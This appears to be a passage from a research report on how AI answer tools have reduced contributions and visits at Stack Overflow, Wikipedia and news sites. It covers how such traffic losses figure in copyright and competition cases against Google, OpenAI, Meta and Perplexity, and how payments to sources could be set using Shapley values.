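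How a loss of visits affects output depends on the source. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the site loses a question, and usually an answer, along with the visit. Wikipedia loses material only if some of the missing readers would have edited it. A newspaper loses income first and publishes less only once it cuts staff or closes. The evidence is good for Stack Overflow and much weaker for Wikipedia. For newspapers, almost no evidence links lost search visits to fewer articles.

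### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The decline began long before ChatGPT. Many programmers blame the site's culture, where moderators were quick to close questions and users could be harsh to beginners. But the number of questions fell by only about 7% a year from the peak to November 2022. At that rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026, and at twice that rate about 61,000.

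Two early studies used comparison groups to estimate ChatGPT's part in the decline. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom could reach ChatGPT only by bypassing a block. The other two covered university-level and research-level mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

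Posts on Stack Overflow fell relative to these sites by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's launch, and by about 25% at the end of that period. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat the 25% as a minimum, because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. The estimate rests on only five sites, so it is not very precise, and the margin of error for the 15% average runs from about 5% to 24%. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, which is only weakly significant.

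In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also measured visits. They predicted what Stack Overflow's traffic would have been without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of other popular websites whose traffic had closely tracked Stack Overflow's. By March 2023 the site was getting about a million fewer visitors a day than predicted, or around 12% fewer. They also compared the number of questions on the 50 most popular topics with the number in the same months a year earlier, and found a marked fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put that fall at roughly 20% within 15 weeks. Contributions therefore seem to have dropped faster than visits, perhaps because a person with a new problem gains more from a chatbot than one who finds an old answer through Google.

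Reddit's communities for programmers showed no such decline. Burtch and colleagues think this is because people go there partly for one another's company, which a chatbot replaces less well than it replaces code. The comparison is incomplete because they had no Reddit data for three of the topics, including JavaScript.

Neither study covers most of the fall from tens of thousands of questions a month to fewer than a thousand, for which there are only raw counts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their estimate past mid-2023 because by then people in Russia and China had good language models, and the models had become much better at mathematics. The comparison sites were therefore no longer a guide to what would have happened without AI.

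### Which questions disappeared

The loss matters because most of the missing questions were not repeats of old ones. Duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, so they could explain at most 3 points of the 25% fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also looked at readers' votes on each post after five weeks. The share of posts with negative scores didn't drop, as it should have if ChatGPT had mainly replaced poor questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 26% fewer questions with an answer accepted by the asker after ChatGPT's launch than before. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that the site lost solved problems as well as unanswerable ones.

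Over a longer period, easy questions declined most. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python programming questions posted between November 2020 and November 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. These grades are rough; when four people graded a sample of 324 questions, they all agreed on only 124. Across 13 programming languages, a second measure, the complexity of the code in the questions, rose by just 5% relative to its earlier trend.

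The number of difficult questions has fallen, although Han and colleagues write that they have become more common. Only their share of all questions has risen. If the mix of basic and advanced questions was the same across the whole site as among Python questions, advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, and basic questions fell by 99%. Han and colleagues estimate a smaller drop in the total number of questions, to about 80% below a trend that was already falling. Even that drop would mean about 28% fewer advanced questions than there would otherwise have been.

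Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's reply to reports of its demise. In the company's latest survey, 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced ones and using the site to check AI-generated answers. The counts are hard to reconcile with any rise in advanced questions on the public site.

When people stop posting basic programming questions publicly, others probably lose less than when they stop posting advanced ones. If a chatbot can answer a basic question correctly from what programmers wrote years ago, a new copy of the answer adds little. Answers to advanced questions are less likely to exist anywhere else.

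### Who stopped contributing

The studies seem to disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose, and concluded that newcomers were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time posters fell by only 8% relative to the comparison sites, against about 22% for people with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15% for those with more. Account age and posting history are different measures, since someone can open an account, read for years and only then post. Burtch and colleagues also counted only questions, whereas much of the decline among experienced users was in answers.

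Later work also points to a loss of experts. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest one reason: an answer earns its author less recognition when fewer people see it.

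Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted active users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT. Those who had mostly asked questions later asked fewer and answered more, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's. Those who had mostly answered gave fewer answers, but the people asking accepted a larger share of them. Some of this would probably have happened without ChatGPT. Users selected because they asked a lot and answered little in one year tend to be less extreme in the next, and here the next year began on the day ChatGPT launched. But this tendency can't explain why the answers came to resemble ChatGPT's.

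### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has had no comparable collapse. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) followed twelve language editions from January 2021 to January 2024. Six were in languages whose speakers could mostly use ChatGPT, such as English, Arabic and Italian. The other six were in languages spoken mainly where it was unavailable for most of the period, such as Russian, Farsi and Vietnamese. Page views, visitors, edits and the number of editors did not fall after ChatGPT's launch. Views and visitors rose, but by less in the languages with access to ChatGPT. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) describes the result as slower growth in use, without a decline.

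The slower growth may have little to do with ChatGPT. The Amharic and Tigrinya editions are tiny compared with the English one and could easily grow at a different rate for unrelated reasons. Totals for a whole edition can also hide losses on particular subjects.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses within English Wikipedia. The researchers gave the titles of 2,206 popular, recently created articles to the model behind early ChatGPT, asked it to write an encyclopedia entry for each, and measured how closely the result matched the real article. Articles that the model could imitate well should lose more readers to it than articles it could not. After ChatGPT's launch, articles in the more similar half got about 29,000 fewer views a month during their first six months, relative to the less similar half. They also got about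 seven fewer edits a month, but the margin of error includes zero, and the estimate for older articles was close to zero.

Views of the similar articles stayed about level while views of the dissimilar articles rose. The main estimate uses only each article's first six months, so it mostly compares different articles before and after the launch. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so articles about later events would tend to count as dissimilar. If 2023 had bigger news stories than 2022, the dissimilar articles would have gained readers, and the result would look the same even if the launch had no effect.

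Both studies cover periods before AI Overviews launched, which seem to have cut English Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5%. It is unknown whether that drop has reduced editing. Lyu and colleagues note that editors may react more slowly than readers, and many edit for reasons that don't depend on how many people read an article. King's College London also points to a cost that visit counts don't capture. AI companies' programs copy so many pages that Wikipedia's servers struggle to keep up, and the money to handle this traffic comes from the same budget as everything else.

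### What newspapers publish and whom they hire

Zhao and Berman, who studied crawler blocking at 30 large news sites, also examined those sites' pages and job advertisements in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*. They found no sign that publishers were using AI to produce more text. After November 2022, the number of interactive elements on news pages, such as buttons and forms, rose by 68% relative to 100 large retail sites, and the amount of code for advertising and embedded content rose by 50%. The number of tags that mark articles and sections fell by 31%, but this result is only weakly significant after correcting for the number of measures tested.

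A redesign can remove article tags from a page without removing any articles, so fewer tags don't necessarily mean fewer articles. But a separate count of web addresses in the Internet Archive shows a moderate decline in article pages and a large rise in images. Zhao and Berman interpret the change as a move towards material that language models can't easily copy. A simpler explanation for the extra advertising code may be that publishers with fewer visitors try to earn more from each.

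Publishers' job advertisements declined overall, but those for writers and editors declined more slowly, and their share of the total held steady or rose. Advertisements indicate whom publishers want to hire, but they don't measure layoffs.

Zhao and Berman's analysis covers the period up to May 2024, before these sites' visits from search began to fall. It therefore shows how publishers responded to the arrival of chatbots, but not how losing a third or more of their search traffic affects a newsroom.

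### Whether AI systems erode their own supply

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues set out the feedback argument most fully. Language models learned to program partly from public questions and answers. If their users stop posting, later models will have less human writing to learn from, and text written by other models is a poor replacement. OpenAI can learn from the questions people now put to ChatGPT, but its competitors and the public can't see them, so the company that leads early gains an advantage as the supply of public questions and answers shrinks.

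Stack Overflow is good evidence for the first half of this argument, because new questions there have almost stopped. Other public work may be declining too. *Coding Alone?* finds that on GitHub, where programmers share code, the link between how much developers produce and how much they take part in public reviews and comments has weakened.

AI systems have not become worse at programming as people post less about it. They became far better at writing code during the same four years in which the number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell by 99%. One reason may be that the site's archive of some 60 million posts is still available. Another may be that developers of AI systems can check code by running it, so they need fewer people to tell them what works. Neither helps much with local news, since neither an archive nor a test can reveal what a town council decided last night. Programming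 may therefore be a poor guide to other fields, even though it has the best data.

New software is harder for models to learn than old software because, as Cornelißen points out, recent frameworks and versions have almost no public discussion. Cornelißen leaves open whether manuals and code alone can make up for this. People still tend to ask other people about topics AI handles badly. Less common programming languages lost a smaller share of their questions, and the share of questions about OpenAI's own programming tools rose nearly 19-fold. If AI answers got worse, more people might return to public forums, but they would need experts there to answer them, and a forum that has lost its best contributors may not recover quickly.

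Some sources have also gained activity. AI Overviews seem to have increased comments on Reddit, at least before AI Mode became widely available. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on new posts, which start discussions, so the result is evidence only of more replies.

### What a long-run test would need

A long-run study can no longer use a site whose users lack AI as a comparison. It could instead compare subjects that AI handles well with subjects it handles badly, as Lyu and colleagues did, but AI keeps improving on the ones it handles badly. The study would also have to count new material wherever people post it. If a programmer moves from Stack Overflow to a project's own forum, the count of Stack Overflow questions falls even though the programmer is still contributing.

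Researchers could measure how much output depends on visits by varying the visits directly. Wikipedia could promote a random set of articles to readers for some months, then compare edits to those articles with edits to the rest. The number of edits gained per thousand extra visits could then help estimate how many edits are lost when AI summaries reduce visits. A study of newspapers would have to track staff numbers and original reporting for several years, because a publisher can keep its reporters for some time after its income falls.

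Measuring the effect on AI itself needs a separate experiment. Researchers could pay experts to publish answers about a random half of a large set of newly released software libraries, then test later models on both halves. If the models did equally well on each, new public answers would matter less for programming than the feedback argument requires. If they did worse on the half without these answers, the difference would show how much the loss of public questions is hurting the models.

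## Use of the measurements in court and competition cases

A publisher that sues over AI answers must prove more than a loss of visits. Under copyright law, it has to show that someone copied its work, and a court may then ask whether the copying harmed the market for that work. Under competition law, it has to show that a dominant company harmed competition by unlawful means. The two claims require different counterfactuals, so a study that helps with one may be of little use for the other.

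### Three kinds of market harm in copyright

The US copyright doctrine of *fair use* permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's value or potential market. Studies of lost visits are relevant to the fourth factor.

Authors and publishers allege that AI causes three kinds of market harm. *Substitution* means that readers use a copy instead of the original. *Lost licensing income* is money that a developer would otherwise have paid for permission to use the work. *Dilution* occurs when a model trained on, say, romance novels produces thousands of new ones, which take sales from the originals without copying any of them. For a free news site, a visit is the nearest thing to a sale, so studies of visits are evidence about substitution. They don't measure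 lost licensing income or dilution.

The US Copyright Office considered all three relevant in its 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, though it admitted that dilution was a new legal question. It also advised that unlicensed training should count against a developer where a licensing market exists, but that there is no such market to harm where licensing isn't feasible. Judges don't have to follow the report.

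Two federal judges in California disagreed about dilution in June 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria wrote that dilution could often decide the fourth fair-use factor in authors' favour. He still ruled for Meta, because the 13 authors suing offered almost no evidence of dilution and Meta's expert found no effect on sales of their books. Chhabria also rejected their claim for lost training fees as circular, since a developer owes a fee only if the use isn't fair. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup rejected the dilution argument, likening it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competing authors.

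Alsup held that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. This was a flat rate, so nobody had to estimate how many sales each book had lost.

An older Supreme Court decision, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), affects which measurements matter. In that case, about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the court told judges to ask what would happen to the market if copying like the defendant's became widespread. It also held that the fourth fair use factor covers only the customers who take the copy in place of the original. If a savage parody destroys demand for a song the way a bad review might, that loss doesn't count.

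### Lost visits when only facts were taken

Copyright protects a writer's expression but not the facts, even if the writer spent months finding them. If an AI Overview rewords a gardening site's advice to pull weeds before they seed, the site may lose a visit, but Google has not taken anything the site owns.

*Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) shows how a court can separate losses caused by copying from losses that would have happened anyway. *The Nation* magazine printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, and *Time* then cancelled its own extract and withheld $12,500 it had agreed to pay. The Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation* and held that once a copyright owner shows a probable causal link between the infringement and a loss, the defendant must prove that the loss would have happened even without the copied expression.

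To apply this rule to AI summaries, researchers would have to isolate the effect of copied expression by comparing real Overviews with versions that give the same facts in independent wording. No experiment has done this. The 39.8% drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen found includes clicks lost from readers who needed only a fact and would have stopped at any accurate summary. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that their experiment cannot show whether an answer is too similar to a protected work or whether a use is fair, but they suggest that it could inform a court's view of market effects.

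A summary can infringe copyright without quoting at length if it follows an article's wording and structure closely enough. In November 2025 the New York judge Colleen McMahon let publishers including Forbes and *The Atlantic* proceed with a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere did this. She decided only that the claim was plausible.

### Google Books

A federal appeals court in New York considered a similar question about search in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned more than 20 million books and let people search them. Each search showed at most three snippets of about an eighth of a page each, and authors argued that the snippets would reduce their sales.

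The court accepted that authors would lose some sales because of Google's snippets. Its example was a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, and the student no longer needs the book. But the biographer's copyright doesn't cover the date, so it doesn't protect against that lost sale. The court ruled for Google partly because the snippets were too short and scattered to replace a book. Even after weeks of searching, the plaintiffs' researchers had pieced together no more than 16% of any one text.

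The judges relied on how the product worked, not on sales data. Abhishek Nagaraj and Imke Reimers later measured the effect of scanning on sales in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* (2023). Google had scanned Harvard's books over five years in an order largely unrelated to demand, so the researchers could compare sales of books scanned early and late. Scanning raised sales of physical editions by 5% to 8%. The gain was larger for less popular books, and sales of the same authors' unscanned works also rose.

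This result supports the court's view that Google Books was not a substitute, but the study covered only books from Harvard whose copyright had expired, which readers could see in full. Full access should have made substitution easier, yet sales rose. However, old and largely forgotten books have more to gain from discovery than a recent bestseller. An AI summary also combines several sources into a finished answer, while Google Books directed the reader to one book.

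The same appeals court was less receptive to sales data in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a case about a charity that scanned whole copyrighted books and lent the copies online. The Archive submitted expert analyses, including one by Reimers, that found no measurable harm to the publishers. The court held that these did not meet the Archive's burden of proving that its lending was harmless. A study that fails to detect a loss may therefore not be enough of a defence, especially if its margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial loss.

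### The cases against OpenAI and Perplexity

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the judge is now considering claims from several news publishers. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the claims cover 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and the judge had not yet decided in early November 2026. Many outside groups support OpenAI, and several of their briefs attack the dilution theory. The US government also told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

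The publishers object both to training AI models on their articles and to retrieving the articles to answer questions. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their 76-page brief of October 23, in which they argue that both uses have the same purpose as the original articles, delivering news to readers, and that OpenAI and Microsoft bear the burden of proof on market harm. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considers the training behind ChatGPT probably fair use, but not fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers.

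Retrieval and training need different evidence. For retrieval, researchers could compare ChatGPT's answers with and without the publishers' current articles, then count how many readers go on to the publishers' sites. For training, they would compare a model that learned from the articles with one that didn't. The browsing studies by Padilla and colleagues and Shi and colleagues measure only what happens when people start using a chatbot, whatever text it learned from, so they don't isolate the effect of training on the articles.

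One of the publishers' arguments may make harm from training harder to prove. PayAuthors reports that the publishers quote the defendants' own experts as admitting that the models did not need news articles to generalise. The publishers use this to argue that the copying was unjustified. But if a model trained without their articles would have drawn away just as many of their readers, the copying did not cause that loss.

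Retrieval is also central to the suit that the *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, filed against the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024. The complaint alleges that Perplexity copies their articles into the database it uses to answer questions, and it quotes Perplexity's invitation to users to "skip the links". The publishers lose a visit when a user does so, but they still need to show that the answer copied protected expression.

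### Why Mehta refused a remedy for publishers

The US government's case over Google's search monopoly concerned different conduct. Mehta had found that Google broke competition law by paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the default search engine. The government then proposed two remedies for publishers. One would have barred Google from exclusive content deals with them and from deals that stopped them offering a rival better terms. The other would have let them withhold their pages from one Google product while staying in another. The News/Media Alliance (2025), a publishers' trade group, had filed a brief asking for a selective opt-out that covered generative AI.

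Judge Mehta accepted that publishers were losing traffic and revenue because AI products answered readers directly, and that they could not realistically leave Google Search (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He refused to ban exclusive deals because the government had not identified any, and refused to require an opt-out because no publisher had testified.

Radsch argues that Agarwal and Sen's experiment now supplies the missing evidence, though too late for that case. But Mehta's second reason was that the remedy had to fit the violation, and Google's illegal default-search contracts were with distributors, not publishers. Even proof that Overviews cut clicks by 40% would not have linked that loss to the contracts.

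The opinion contains one figure relevant to Google's claim about extra searching. Mehta (2025) found in *United States v. Google LLC* that US searches on Google had risen by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews began. Even if Overviews caused the whole rise, the extra searches would replace few of the lost visits. At the click rates in Agarwal and Sen's draft, total searches would have to rise by about 18% to restore the original number of clicks.

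Both sides have appealed (U.S. Department of Justice, *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States*, 2026). They asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### The Helena, Chegg and Penske suits

Publishers also sued Google directly, and Mehta dismissed three of their suits in 2026. The owners of small newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi lost in March. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reports that Mehta found they lacked standing (the legal right to bring the claim) and had not plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news.

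The education company Chegg and Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, lost their cases against Google in September. They had argued that Google forced publishers to let it use their pages for AI in exchange for search traffic. Mehta held that the companies had shown only a hope of receiving visits, not an agreement to make such a trade, explaining that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

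Penske also alleged *tying*, which means making customers accept one product to get another. Mehta saw Search and AI Overviews as a single product, so one could not be tied to the other. 久遠 (2026) reports in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* that a claim of attempted monopolisation failed because the companies had defined the market too vaguely, and that Mehta did not examine their claims under state law.

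Better traffic data would probably not have saved these suits. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Mehta could therefore accept that Overviews had taken a large share of Penske's visits and still reject its legal theory. Agarwal and Sen also caution that their experiment doesn't define a market, show exclusionary conduct or establish a violation of competition law.

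*The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) proposes a theory that Mehta has not rejected. Google acquires pages both to index them and to train and support its AI. Singh argues that Google uses its power as a dominant buyer to make publishers who need indexing also supply their pages for AI use. If a court agreed, the main loss would be the price that publishers could have charged for the AI use, and lost visits would be only indirect evidence of that price. The opt-out that Google released in 2026 makes this tie between indexing and AI use harder to prove for the months since.

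### Inquiries in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India

EU law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google had broken this rule by using publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment, and without letting publishers refuse and still appear in Google Search. Radsch wrote in November 2026 that the investigation was still under way.

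The Commission has used traffic data against Google before. In its 2017 decision on Google's shopping service, it cited sudden drops in Google traffic to certain rival sites, of 85% in Britain and up to 92% in Germany, after Google demoted them. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission had to prove that Google's conduct could harm competition, but the court did not require a particular method, so a randomised experiment would strengthen a case but is not essential.

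That precedent concerned *self-preferencing*, in which a company favours its own service over rivals'. Agarwal and Sen suggest that regulators might see AI Overviews the same way, since Google makes them and usually puts them first. Almost all the lost clicks in their experiment came from Overviews at the top of the page, which makes placement relevant to such a case. The Commission would still have to show that Google and publishers compete, and that the placement isn't simply a better way to answer a search.

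Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act without proving that a company has broken the law. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA impose rules on how Google behaves. The CMA needs evidence that a rule is justified and proportionate, but it does not have to estimate each publisher's loss. In 2026 it used this power to require the opt-out. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reports complaints that the opt-out's nine-month timetable was too slow. Jason Kint, who heads a publishers' association, also objected that the remedy does nothing about pages Google has already used for training.

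Radsch adds that the competition authorities in Brazil and India are examining how Google's AI search affects publishers. The Brazilian inquiry concerns payment, so a traffic estimate alone would not settle it.

### Which effect fits which legal question

| Legal question | Comparison needed | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Does an AI answer replace the page it copied? | The same search, with an answer that has none of the page's expression | Effect per display |
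| Would widespread copying of this kind harm the market? | A service that copies no protected expression from any source | Effect of availability |
| How many visits did one publisher lose because a service copied its work? | The same service without that publisher's work | Effect of inclusion |
| Did Google harm rivals by putting its own answers first? | A results page with the answers lower down or absent | Effect per display by position, and effect of availability |
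| Did Google harm publishers by denying them a choice? | Publishers free to refuse or to charge | None of the three alone |

None of these measurements fits the legal questions perfectly. In copyright cases, the effect of making AI answers available is likely to overstate the relevant harm, because it includes readers who stopped visiting the source because the answers gave them facts that anyone may repeat.

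The result for a single publisher can reverse depending on whether the court measures the effect of copying all the sites or only that publisher's. In the earlier example, two gardening sites each had 30 visits a day before the summary and 20 afterwards, but a site that opted out alone had only 15. Suppose both sites sue for copyright infringement. On fair use, *Campbell* directs the judge to consider copying from all such sites, which took a third of their visits. On damages for site A, Google could argue that the proper comparison is a summary that used only site B. Site A would then have had 15 visits a day, so copying its pages gave it five more. Site A could therefore win on market harm and still fail to prove that it lost any visits because Google copied its own pages.

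US copyright law also lets a publisher claim a reasonable licence fee or the infringer's profits from the copying. If it registered its works in time, it can instead claim *statutory damages*, usually between $750 and $30,000 per work, without proving a loss. PayAuthors reports that the news publishers want the court to count each article as a separate work. At $750 each, 10.8 million articles would come to $8.1 billion. The total would be far lower if each newspaper issue counted as one work.

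### Calculating one publisher's loss

A claim for lost profits starts with the visits the publisher would have had without the unlawful conduct. In an invented example, that conduct is Google's launch of Overviews, and a publisher's visits from Google fell from 12 million in the year before the launch to 9 million in the year after. Over the same period, visits to similar sites whose readers had no Overviews fell by 10%.

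| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected visits (12 million less 10%) | 10.8 million |
| Actual visits | 9 million |
| Lost visits | 1.8 million |
| Income at 7 cents a visit (3 from advertising, 4 from subscriptions) | $126,000 |
| Less costs saved by serving fewer pages | $6,000 |
| Lost profit | $120,000 |

Without the comparison sites, the publisher would have claimed for 3 million lost visits instead of 1.8 million. The choice of comparison sites matters just as much. If visits to them had fallen by 15%, the publisher's loss would be 1.2 million visits, and if by 25%, there would be no loss. The calculation should also use the income per visit from the readers who stopped coming, since they may have been more or less likely to subscribe than those who still came.

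US antitrust law triples proven damages, so this publisher could recover $360,000. Once a plaintiff has proved that the violation caused it some loss, courts accept a reasonable estimate of the amount, but the estimate must match the legal theory. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a damages model for a group of cable customers because it combined the effects of four alleged wrongs, when only one remained in the case. Similarly, a publisher that proved only that Google should have offered an opt-out could not claim its whole loss from Overviews. It would have to show how it and its rivals would have used that choice.

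### Why an average cannot prove an individual loss

A publisher can't reliably estimate its own loss by skipping the comparison and applying a published average to its traffic, because the average may combine gains and losses. If five publishers each lose 30% of their visits and five of the same size each gain 10%, the average is a 10% loss, although none of the ten lost 10%. In Meyer and colleagues' German study, larger outlets lost visits and smaller ones gained them while the average stayed level.

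The average also doesn't show which visits a publisher lost. Radsch reports that 73% of searches with an Overview ended without a click, compared with 54% when the extension hid the Overview. So the Overview accounts for a net 19 of every 73 searches that ended without a click, about a quarter. Most of the others would probably have ended the same way without it. Even if someone would have clicked, the visit might have gone to any site on the page.

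Courts sometimes accept averages as evidence about individuals. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at a meat plant sued for unpaid time spent putting on protective gear, which their employer had not recorded. The Supreme Court let them rely on average times from a sample because the workers did similar jobs and each could have used the same sample in a separate suit. An average for thousands of websites is poorer evidence about any one of them, since a recipe site and an investigative newspaper attract different searches. An average for local newspapers with similar readers and subjects would be easier to defend as evidence about one of those newspapers.

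A publisher can estimate its own loss more accurately by using its records for individual search terms. It could compare clicks from terms that began to trigger Overviews with clicks from similar terms that never did, provided someone had recorded when the Overviews appeared. Google probably has better evidence from its own experiments, which might cover enough searches to estimate the effect on a single large site. In a US lawsuit, a publisher can demand this evidence, but usually only after its claim survives a motion to dismiss. The Helena, Chegg and Penske claims did not reach that stage.

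## Use of the measurements in setting payments

A publisher and an AI company can agree on a payment, or a government can require one, even if no one has broken the law, unlike damages awarded by a court. Whoever sets the payment still has to decide what it is for. It could make up for income the source has lost, reward what the source contributed to the answers, or reflect how much the AI company earns from the source's content.

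### Three sums for the same answer

Suppose people make 1,000 searches about weedy lawns, and Google's summary draws on three gardening sites. Sites A and B both explain when to pull the weeds, and site C gives herbicide doses. Because of the summary, A loses 100 visits and B loses 50, but C gains 50. Each visit is worth 2 cents to the site. Google earns $20 from the searches and divides half of it among the sites according to what each adds to the answer. The last column shows the income Google would lose without each site. All the numbers are invented.

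| Site | Income lost with the visits | Share for contribution | Value to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $3 | $0 |
| B | $1 | $3 | $0 |
| C | −$1 (a gain) | $4 | $1 |
| All three | $2 | $10 | $5 |

Google would earn just as much if it lost just one of A and B, because they give the same advice. But if it lost all three sites, it would have no useful summary, so the sites are worth much more as a group than the $1 total of their individual values.

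Site C contributes the most but gains visits, so a payment for losses would give it nothing. Reddit may be a real example, since AI Overviews seem to have increased comments there for a time.

If the three sites bargained together, they would want at least the $2 they had lost, and Google would rather do without them than pay more than $5. A $10 payout would therefore not last, however fairly Google divided it. A site that bargains alone is in a weaker position. Google doesn't need A while it has B, and A might lose even more visits by leaving, as Shepard's site did.

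### The advertising value of lost visits

English Wikipedia seems to have lost roughly 100 million monthly visits, judging by its German and French editions. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan valued those visits by calculating how much money a similar site with advertisements would have lost.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising spaces per page | 5.22 | 5.22 |
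| Share of spaces filled | 75% | 90% |
| Publisher's share of advertisers' spending | 70% | 70% |
| Price per thousand advertisements shown | $3.28 | $9.37 |
| Income per thousand page views | $8.99 | $30.81 |
| Income lost per month | $0.90 million | $3.09 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives the income per thousand page views, which works out at 1 to 3 cents a visit. If the monthly effect stayed the same, the loss over a year would be $10.8 million to $37.1 million.

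Most of the gap between the low and high figures comes from the price of advertisements. Both prices are from an industry benchmark that includes internet television, so they may not suit an encyclopedia. The number of advertising spaces comes from a study of mainstream news articles.

The calculation also assumes that each lost visit would have been a single page view. Links between articles account for about 40% of Wikipedia's traffic, so each visit from outside leads, on average, to about two-thirds of a further page view. If the missing readers would have browsed as much as other readers do, the loss would be two-thirds larger. They probably would have browsed less, since many wanted only a fact. The total also leaves out subscriptions, and it covers only articles with enough readers in both English and the comparison language.

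Even an accurate estimate of lost income may be a poor basis for payment. Wikipedia, which carries no advertising, would get nothing. A site that started in 2025 would have no earlier traffic to compare with. And a site can lose visits to a summary that used none of its pages, in which case Google would be paying the site for competing with it rather than for using its content.

### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

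To measure contribution, Google could remove one source at a time and see how much worse the answer gets. In the lawn example, removing only A or only B doesn't make the answer worse, so both would earn nothing, although the advice on pulling weeds came from them.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, solves this problem. A source's Shapley value is the average of what it contributes when the sources are added one by one in every possible order. Suppose the advice on pulling weeds is worth 6 points out of 10, whether it comes from A, B or both, and the herbicide doses are worth 4.

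| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **4** |

The averages always add up to the value of the full answer. Sources that contribute equally get equal amounts, and a source that adds nothing gets nothing. A source's values can also be added up over many searches. The payment for one search is then

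share of income paid out × income from the search × source's value ÷ sum of all the sources' values

For the 1,000 lawn searches, site A gets 0.5 × $20 × 3/10, or $3. The Shapley value determines only how to divide the shared money. Someone still has to decide how much of its income Google should share, which is half in this example.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, tested the method on Amazon reviews of 24 products. They wrote two questions about each product. For every question, their system found the eight most relevant reviews, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a summary from each of the 255 combinations of them. GPT-4o then scored each summary four times, from 0 to 10, for how much relevant information it covered. For a question about the quality of a game controller, the full set of reviews was worth 9 points. The method credited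 1.83 of these points to a review that compared the controller with a faulty one from eBay, and 0.17 to one that mostly praised the fast shipping.

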